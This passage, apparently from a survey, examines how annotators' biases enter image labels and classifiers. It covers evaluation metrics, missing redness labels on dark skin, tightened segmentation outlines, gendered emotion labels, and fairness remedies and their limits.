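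Only simulated annotators provide a complete check, because the researcher knows the priors that produced their labels. The simulation should use the same grids as the real experiment and add enough noise to make the simulated people about as consistent as the real ones. For the arrangements of varied faces, Higashi simulated some people who differed only in positive weights and others who differed by a free transform. When the simulated people differed by a free transform, the model that allowed for it had an advantage of 0.009, compared with 0.002 in the real data, so real people probably differed less in this way than the simulated ones. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the simulated judgments were easier to predict. The average person's judgments correlated at 0.45 with the simulated judgments and at 0.30 with the real ones.

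The simulation also exposed a training failure. When the simulated people differed only in positive weights, the free transform should have had no advantage, but it did better by 0.028. On some runs, the simpler model had stopped using the individual descriptions, as the variational encoder had. When Higashi fitted each person's description directly, without the encoder, the difference fell to 0.001. Without simulated people, a researcher could easily have mistaken this failure for a finding about how people differ.

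Another control concerns a model that was more flexible than it looked. The model with positive weights should be unable to represent someone whose taste is the reverse of the crowd's. But it learns its own map, and the map can contain the same axis twice, pointing in opposite directions. Suppose one axis measures how abstract a painting is and another how figurative it is, so that each is the negative of the other. With weights s₁ and s₂, the predicted rating is

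s₁x + s₂(−x) = (s₁ − s₂)x.

Positive weights can describe opposite tastes. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 describe someone who likes abstract paintings, and weights of 0.5 and 1.5 describe someone who dislikes them. With the artworks, the model that was meant to rule out reversals still assigned 16% of raters a taste for or against abstraction opposite to the crowd's, almost the same as the 17% from the free transform. A small difference in accuracy between the two models is therefore not evidence that reversals are absent.

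To deal with this, Higashi estimated each rater's weights directly from their own ratings and measured how much worse the predictions became when the weights had to have the same signs as the crowd's. The correlation fell by 0.046 on average for artworks, but hardly changed or even improved for two sets of facial attractiveness ratings. In a simulation where 10% of raters had reversed tastes, this check flagged 10.4% of them, while the two models differed by only 0.005.

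The check covered ratings of attractiveness, so it doesn't show whether some annotators associate dark skin with masculinity when they judge similarity. A learned map could also represent this association, using an extra axis from light-skinned women to dark-skinned men that has a large weight for only those annotators. Some annotators may therefore make this association even though positive weights perform well on similarity judgments.

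### Comparing patterns of agreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, propose two measures for models that predict each annotator's labels. The *difference of inter-annotator consistency* (DIC) tests whether the predicted annotators agree with each other to the same extent as the real ones. For each pair of people, the researcher calculates Cohen's kappa, a measure like Fleiss' kappa but for two people, once from their real labels and once from the predicted labels. With the real values in a table M and the predicted ones in a table M′,

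DIC = ‖M − M′‖ / ‖M‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. A score of 0 is perfect.

Suppose two annotators have a kappa of 0.6 with each other, and a third has a kappa of 0.2 with each of them. A model that predicts the majority label for everyone gives all three pairs a kappa of 1. If we include each annotator's kappa of 1 with themselves, this model has a DIC of 0.86, while a model whose kappa for each pair is off by 0.1 has a DIC of 0.12.

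Zhang and colleagues compared several models, including QuMAB, on the city photographs and video clips used in QuMAB's earlier tests. D-LEMA is an older model that combines several learners.

| DIC (lower is better) | Random labels | Majority label for everyone | D-LEMA | QuMAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Healthiness | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Safety | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
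| Liveliness | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Orderliness | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Emotion in video clips | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The most useful column is the one for the majority label, which ignores individual differences completely. D-LEMA did no better than this on three of the five impressions, and even QuMAB did only slightly better on orderliness. Accuracy alone can miss individual differences. On safety, MaDL was slightly less accurate than D-LEMA (46% against 47%), but its DIC was better (0.29 against 0.36).

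The second measure, *behavior alignment explainability* (BAE), applies to the model's internal descriptions of annotators. It compares how similar these descriptions are with how much the people really agree:

BAE = 1 − ‖S_model − S_true‖ / ‖S_true‖.

Higher scores are better. QuMAB scored between 0.29 and 0.54, and giving every annotator the same description scored between 0.15 and 0.23. This measure is less convincing than DIC because it compares cosine similarities (in S_model) with kappas (in S_true). Two people with a kappa of 0.6 need not have descriptions with a cosine similarity of 0.6, so a model can rank all the pairs correctly and still get a poor score.

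Another serious flaw of DIC is that its score wouldn't change if a model swapped "safe" and "unsafe" in all its predictions, because every kappa would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues rightly recommend reporting accuracy alongside it, which would reveal the swap. But accuracy at predicting annotators' labels can't reveal a bias that the annotators share, and neither can DIC or BAE, because all three use the annotators' own labels as the standard. DIC also requires people to label the same images, so it suits class labels better than grids that only one person has sorted.

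### Outside labels

The last test uses information that the model didn't receive. Kim and colleagues asked annotators to name their groups and used the names only for evaluation. For the four annotators they examined, the weights matched the attributes in the names. This is good evidence that the dimensions represent the attributes the researchers think they do, although giving the map exactly four dimensions, one for each attribute in the instructions, had made the task easier. It is weaker evidence about priors, because a name like "Black, White" shows which attribute the annotator used but not whether habit or context led them to it.

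In the experiments that Higashi reanalysed, participants described their strategy in writing after the arrangement task. A model that learned the link between these descriptions and people's weights could predict a new person's arrangements from their description alone. Its predictions correlated with the arrangements more strongly than the average person's judgments did, by 0.017 in one experiment and 0.008 in the other. The gains are small, but they can't come from the model reusing a person's judgments, because the text is separate from the arrangements.

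For class labels, the equivalent is a set of known answers. Wullschleger and colleagues fitted their models once with the true labels and once without, and compared the results. Estimates of annotators' ability agreed well on five of the six datasets. Estimates of an image's difficulty were less reliable, and the chance of guessing correctly was the hardest quantity to recover. A researcher might therefore trust such a model's ranking of annotators but not its estimates of image difficulty or guessing.

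Outside labels can reveal a shared bias only if they are free of it. Higashi found that positions on one map of faces predicted ratings of warmth, competence, femininity and youth fairly well. Those ratings also came from people looking at faces, so if both groups shared a bias towards seeing certain faces as less warm, the map and the ratings would still agree. A colorimeter reading of someone's skin doesn't have this problem. No such instrument exists for warmth, so the most a researcher can do is use matched probes.

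## Training classifiers on the labels

Annotators' biases can harm the people in the photographs once someone trains a classifier on the labels, mainly in two ways. When annotators group images by similarity, a model trained on the groupings can encode skin colour or gender although nobody asked for either. Class labels can also contain more errors for some groups of people than for others, and a classifier may learn these errors along with its task.

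### Attributes that nobody labelled

Andrews and colleagues trained their network only on odd-one-out choices, without labels for gender or ethnicity, but some of its dimensions closely matched the categories male, female, Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. Across six collections of photographs, a face's position on these dimensions alone could be used to classify such attributes about as well as networks trained on attribute labels.

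The task's design made this result more likely. Andrews and colleagues had selected faces that varied in apparent gender, age and ethnicity, and they told annotators to ignore expression, lighting and the like, which left fewer other things to compare.

Whether an encoded attribute does harm depends on how people use the model. An app that suggests similar faces would tend to suggest people of the same skin colour. A smile detector built on the same map could treat people differently by skin colour if that helped it match its training labels.

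### A model that copies the labels

Suppose a dataset has two groups, one light-skinned and one dark-skinned, each with 500 smiling and 500 unsmiling faces. Annotators miss 25 smiles in the light-skinned group and 100 in the dark-skinned group, and label all the unsmiling faces correctly. One model learns to copy these labels exactly, and another always predicts the true label.

| | Light-skinned | Dark-skinned |
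|---|---|---|
| Copying model: smiles found, according to the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Copying model: smiles really found | 95% | 80% |
| Perfect model: agreement with the labels | 97.5% | 90% |
| Perfect model: apparent false alarms | 4.8% | 16.7% |

When tested against the labels, the model that copies them gets a perfect score in both groups. The model that classifies every image correctly looks both less accurate and unfair, because every smile the annotators missed counts as its mistake.

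A classifier can only copy errors that follow a pattern. If annotators missed the 100 smiles at random, a classifier that picks the likelier label would still call all 500 faces smiling, since four out of five have that label. But if they missed the faint smiles, the classifier can learn to label faintly smiling dark-skinned faces as not smiling.

Requiring a classifier to be fair does not help if fairness is measured with the same labels. Wang and colleagues construct an example in which a classifier seems to find half of the positive cases in each group, but actually finds half in one and two thirds in the other. In their experiments, enforcing equal detection rates on noisy labels could leave a classifier unable to tell the classes apart at all.

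### Redness on dark skin

An October 2026 audit by Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, found a pattern of this kind in labels from experts. It examined SkinCon, a dataset in which dermatologists labelled 3,230 photographs of skin diseases for 48 visible signs. Removing near duplicates left 2,217 photographs, of which 242 showed dark skin. The audit compared dark and light skin within the same disease, so a different mix of diseases in the two groups cannot explain the results.

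The odds of a redness label on dark skin were 0.17 times those on light skin. At that ratio, if half of the light-skinned patients with a given disease had the label, about 15% of the dark-skinned patients with it would. Labels for darkened and lightened patches were more likely on dark skin. Labels for raised bumps and scaling, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

Li and colleagues then trained a model on the labels and tested it on photographs not used in training. They never gave the model anyone's skin type, but the odds ratio for redness in its predicted probabilities was 0.25. The difference from 0.17 may partly come from comparing probabilities with yes-or-no labels, because it disappeared when they converted the predictions to yes-or-no answers.

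| Odds on dark skin relative to light skin | Labels | Model's yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redness | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Darkened patches | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| Lightened patches | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Software for finding label errors did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested three detectors on 643 photographs without a redness label. For 188 of these, captions checked by dermatologists mentioned redness, so the label was probably missing. The detectors had to rank these photographs above the others. The first, which finds labels that conflict with the model's predictions, had an AUC of 0.63. The second, which follows the model's predictions over the course of training, had 0.65, and the third, which measures how little evidence the model has, had 0.48. A baseline that used only the disease and how often that disease had a redness label reached 0.72.

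Acting on the detectors' flags could even have made the labels worse. The disagreement-based detector flagged existing redness labels about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, but flagged missing ones only about half as often on dark skin. Someone who acted on these flags without checking them would have removed redness labels mostly from images of dark skin, which already had too few.

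The likely explanation is that redness has less contrast on dark skin, so annotators miss it in photographs, and a model trained on their labels learns to miss it too. If so, among photographs not labelled as showing redness, the captions should mention it more often for dark skin than for light skin. Li and colleagues could not confirm this because their estimate was too imprecise. The caption writers had also seen the same photographs and may have missed the same signs. The detectors did worse than the baseline on light skin as well, so their failure is not specific to dark skin.

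Part of the difference in the pigment labels may be real, because inflammation leaves dark patches more often on darker skin. The audit cannot measure how much. The annotators were experts, so hiring better-qualified people is not an obvious solution. Modelling each annotator's tendencies would not help much either if nearly everyone finds redness hard to see on dark skin.

### Outlines drawn too tightly

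In some tasks, annotators mark which pixels belong to an object, and their errors are in where they place its edge. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (May 2026), Parikh, Frank and colleagues introduced such errors deliberately. They took 30,000 photographs of faces with existing outlines and shrank some of the women's outlines, leaving the men's unchanged. This let them compare a model's results with both the altered and the original outlines.

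As the share of altered women's outlines rose from zero to 100%, the distance between the network's average representations of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0. The outlines don't record gender, but when women's outlines are tighter, gender helps the network predict them, so the network encodes it more strongly. Errors in labels can therefore also make a model encode a sensitive attribute.

Scores against the altered labels were misleading. Parikh and colleagues measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. With half of the women's outlines altered, the model's overlap with the labels was 11.4 points lower for women than for men. With three quarters altered, the gap fell to 10.0 points, which made the model look fairer. Measured against the original outlines, the gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

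In this study, a detector based on disagreement found errors. The error rate it estimated for women's outlines rose from 3.1% with none altered to 15.0% with half altered, while the rate for men's outlines stayed around 3%. When all the women's outlines were altered, the signal weakened because the model had learned to predict tight outlines. The poor results on redness fit this explanation. Such a detector needs enough correct labels in the affected group to detect the errors.

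The evidence from naturally occurring labels is less clear. On images of skin lesions that several people had outlined, the estimated error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers changed anything. Lesions with less contrast are also harder for the model to outline, so some of the difference may come from the model's mistakes.

### Earlier evidence from faces

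In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) asked whether annotators call women happy more readily than men with the same expression. They used software to detect raised cheeks and lifted lip corners, two muscle movements that define a happy face in a standard coding system. The table gives the share of faces labelled "happy" when the software detected both.

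| Dataset | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| Chicago Face Database (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet, labelled by people (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| AffectNet, labelled by a model (web) | 90.7% | 93.4% |

The differences were statistically significant for all the web photographs but not for either laboratory collection. Having about 40 annotators per image did not remove the gap in RAF-DB. Chen and Joo also found that annotators labelled men as angry more often than women with the same muscle movements. They found no systematic difference by race, though most of the people in these datasets were White.

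The software's errors could explain part of the gap in happiness labels. It was right about 86% to 89% of the time for both men and women, but the comparison is still unfair if women smile more often in web photographs. Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men are smiling, and the software is right 88% of the time for both. Among the faces where it detects a smile, about 92% of the women and 83% of the men are really smiling, so an annotator who made no mistakes would produce a gap of nearly nine points. However, a similar gap should appear among the faces where the software detects no smile, and in RAF-DB there was none. Chen and Joo also cite psychological experiments in which observers saw women as happier than men whose smiles were equally strong. Some bias is likely, but probably less than the table suggests.

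Chen and Joo also trained a classifier on ExpW and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36.3% of both men and women were happy. It classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy, a gap of 5.7 points. When they changed some of the labels before training so that men and women with the same muscle movements were equally likely to be labelled "happy", the gap fell to 0.5 points. They had also balanced this second training set by gender and expression, so the changed labels may not explain the whole reduction. The original gap matters in practice because some companies use software to judge applicants' expressions in video interviews.

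A smaller experiment varied the annotators instead. In *Bias in Face Image Classification Machine Learning Models*, Kafkalias, Herodotou and colleagues (2022) had 388 people label photographs from the Chicago Face Database and trained a separate model on the labels from each group. The models recognised gender correctly 93% of the time when trained on labels from White annotators and 81% when trained on labels from Black annotators. Their accuracy at rating attractiveness as low, medium or high ranged from 23% with labels from Latino annotators to 47% with labels from White annotators.

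Much of this variation may come from the small samples. Kafkalias and colleagues had labels from Latino annotators for only 114 faces, compared with 597 from White annotators. Cutting the White annotators' set to 128 faces lowered accuracy on gender from 93% to 88%. If a fifth of about 120 faces formed the test set, an accuracy of 45% would have a standard error of about 10 points. Accuracy was also measured against an average of other people's ratings, so a low score on attractiveness only means that a group disagreed with those raters. The accuracies cover all the faces together and don't show whether accuracy was lower for any group of people in the photographs.

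### What the remedies require

Most remedies need information that the original labels do not contain.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping or shrinking a dimension | A dimension that holds all of the attribute and little else | Other dimensions may still contain the attribute |
| Reweighting annotators | Some annotators without the bias, and a way to identify them | A shared bias remains |
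| Correcting noise by group | Each person's group and the error rates for that group | Wrong rates create new errors |
| Relabelling | A better measurement or better instructions | New labels may repeat the old errors |
| Testing on independent labels | Known answers from another source for every group | Shows unfairness without removing it |

Dropping a dimension is simplest when the map has one dimension per attribute, as Kim and colleagues intended. In Andrews and colleagues' map, some dimensions nearly duplicate others, so deleting one of a pair would leave more than 80% of its variation in the other.

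A more thorough approach is to train the whole network so that its internal features no longer reveal the person's group. Parikh and colleagues compared three such methods with several alternatives. The table shows the difference between the groups' overlap with the reference outlines, in percentage points. For the faces and lesions, the researchers altered or replaced half of one group's outlines.

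| Method | Faces | Cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 5.5 | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| Fairness constraints | 5.6–5.8 | 3.4–3.6 | 13.1–13.9 |
| Removing group information | 5.5–6.7 | 3.7–3.9 | 13.0–13.9 |
| Training designed for noisy labels | 5.8–7.9 | 3.7–5.0 | 14.6–14.7 |
| Using one group's labelling style for everyone | 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.7 |

Removing group information helped with the lesions but made no difference for the faces. It can also remove information the model needs. For example, it may be harder to train a model to recognise redness on dark skin if the model cannot represent skin colour.

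Parikh and colleagues' method, in the bottom row, keeps the group information. During training, the network learns a separate adjustment for each group, which absorbs the difference in how annotators labelled that group. Afterwards, it applies the reference group's adjustment to everyone. When the researchers altered all the women's outlines, the method reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points. It needs a group with better labels and someone who can identify that group. If annotators labelled every group badly, it will spread one group's errors to all the others.

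Reweighting annotators requires outside information too. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns tasks to annotators to keep the combined labels accurate while limiting differences in error rates between groups. It first needs some items with known answers and sensitive attributes. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing annotators. Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh (2023), in *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*, studied crowd workers who had judged whether defendants would reoffend or whether comments were toxic, and found that workers could be both accurate and unfair. Excluding the unfair workers might therefore leave a less accurate set of labels.

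One can also adjust the vote instead of the voters. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, show that a majority vote in a small crowd can enlarge a bias that the annotators share. Their remedy, FairCrowd, changes the threshold for each group until the groups receive positive labels at nearly the same rate. For two groups of equal size, the thresholds become

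0.5 + β and 0.5 − β,

where β is the smallest adjustment that brings the rates close enough. With five annotators, it might accept a smile on a dark-skinned face after two votes and require four on a light-skinned face. It decides borderline cases at random when neither choice gives the right rate.

FairCrowd doesn't need true answers, but equalising the rates makes sense only if the groups' true rates are equal, as they are in the example with 500 smiles in each group. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a collection are smiling, equalising the rates means mislabelling at least 10% of the faces.

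Correcting noise with separate error rates for each group avoids that assumption because it allows the true rates to differ. Wang and colleagues apply the correction to the fairness requirement as well as to the loss, so that the classifier does not learn to be fair only on the noisy labels. The error rates are still difficult to obtain.

To relabel the images, Chen and Joo treated muscle movements as the better measurement. They changed randomly chosen labels, which balanced the totals but could give an individual face a wrong label. They consider relabelling undesirable, partly because it might legally count as training on falsified data. Their preferred method keeps the original labels and trains the network to treat faces with the same muscle movements alike. Over repeated runs, this reduced the gap between women and men from 5.9 points to 0.6, while the best of four other methods reduced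 it to 2.9. With a smaller network and less data, the gap was still 2.8 points. Both methods require the software that measures muscle movements to be equally reliable for men and women.

No equivalent software exists for redness. Li and colleagues recommend that instructions describe how redness looks on dark skin, where it is often violet or dusky. This takes little effort and addresses the likely cause directly, but they have not tested whether it improves the labels.

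Testing whether any of these remedies has worked requires independent answers, which should not come from annotators who saw the same photographs. For redness, they could come from an in-person examination. In the smiling example, 100 smiling faces from each group with known answers would be enough to detect the difference between 95% and 80%, because the standard error of that difference would be about 4.6 points.

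### Whether separating priors makes a classifier fairer

No published study appears to have shown that separating annotators' priors from the images makes an image classifier fairer, and Kim and colleagues did not test fairness.

Separation may also not be enough. Even if a researcher estimates every annotator's weights perfectly and removes them, the remaining map still has an axis for skin colour if enough people used it. Better separation may even make that axis cleaner and easier for a classifier to use. The method removes the differences between annotators, which may have little to do with errors that harm the people shown.

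The closest tests concern defendants and comments instead of images, and their results are discouraging. Lazier and colleagues compared majority voting with two methods that estimate each worker's error rates, including Dawid-Skene. Neither method was substantially better than majority voting, and classifiers trained on the combined labels remained unfair even with training methods designed for fairness. This is unsurprising because both methods assume that a worker makes the same errors no matter whom the item is about.

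Singer and colleagues compared FairCrowd with an older method that does estimate a separate bias for each annotator and each group. Applying FairCrowd to a simple majority vote worked at least as well on simulated data and on the judgments about defendants. The older method did not finish within 30 hours on the two larger datasets. Describing annotators in more detail therefore brought no visible benefit, though one real dataset is too little to settle the question.

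Parikh and colleagues' method is more encouraging because it separates labelling style from the images and made the results fairer. But it learns one style for each group of people shown in the images, not one for each annotator. A direct test would be to train one classifier on pooled labels and another on labels corrected for individual annotators' priors, then compare their errors in each group using independent answers.

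### Misusing the estimates

The same models can be used to sort people by skin colour. The network of Andrews and colleagues can place any new photograph on its map, so an employer or a police force could rank faces along the dimension for dark skin without collecting race labels. Such a system might be hard to notice, because nothing in its data would have to be called "race". Andrews and colleagues say that they do not condone classifying people by gender or race, and their licence allows only non-commercial use, but neither makes such use technically harder. The people in the photographs had not consented to the research, so the paper shows artificial faces instead of theirs.

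Annotators are also at risk. Higashi's encoder needs so few judgments that a platform could use a similar one to favour workers whose judgments suit a client, without telling the others why they get less work.

How well the estimates reveal someone's background is less certain, as the conflicting results on ancestry showed. Kafkalias and colleagues predicted an annotator's gender from their labels with 66% accuracy and their race with 70%. The gender result is better evidence, because 52% of the annotators were men but 69% were White. Guessing "White" every time would have been about as accurate as the race predictions if the labels were split in the same proportions as the annotators.

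Removing names does not prevent this kind of profiling, since the estimates come from the answers. But other researchers need each person's answers to check a dataset for bias. A reasonable compromise would be to share those answers only with researchers who agree not to profile individuals. The combined labels could be public.
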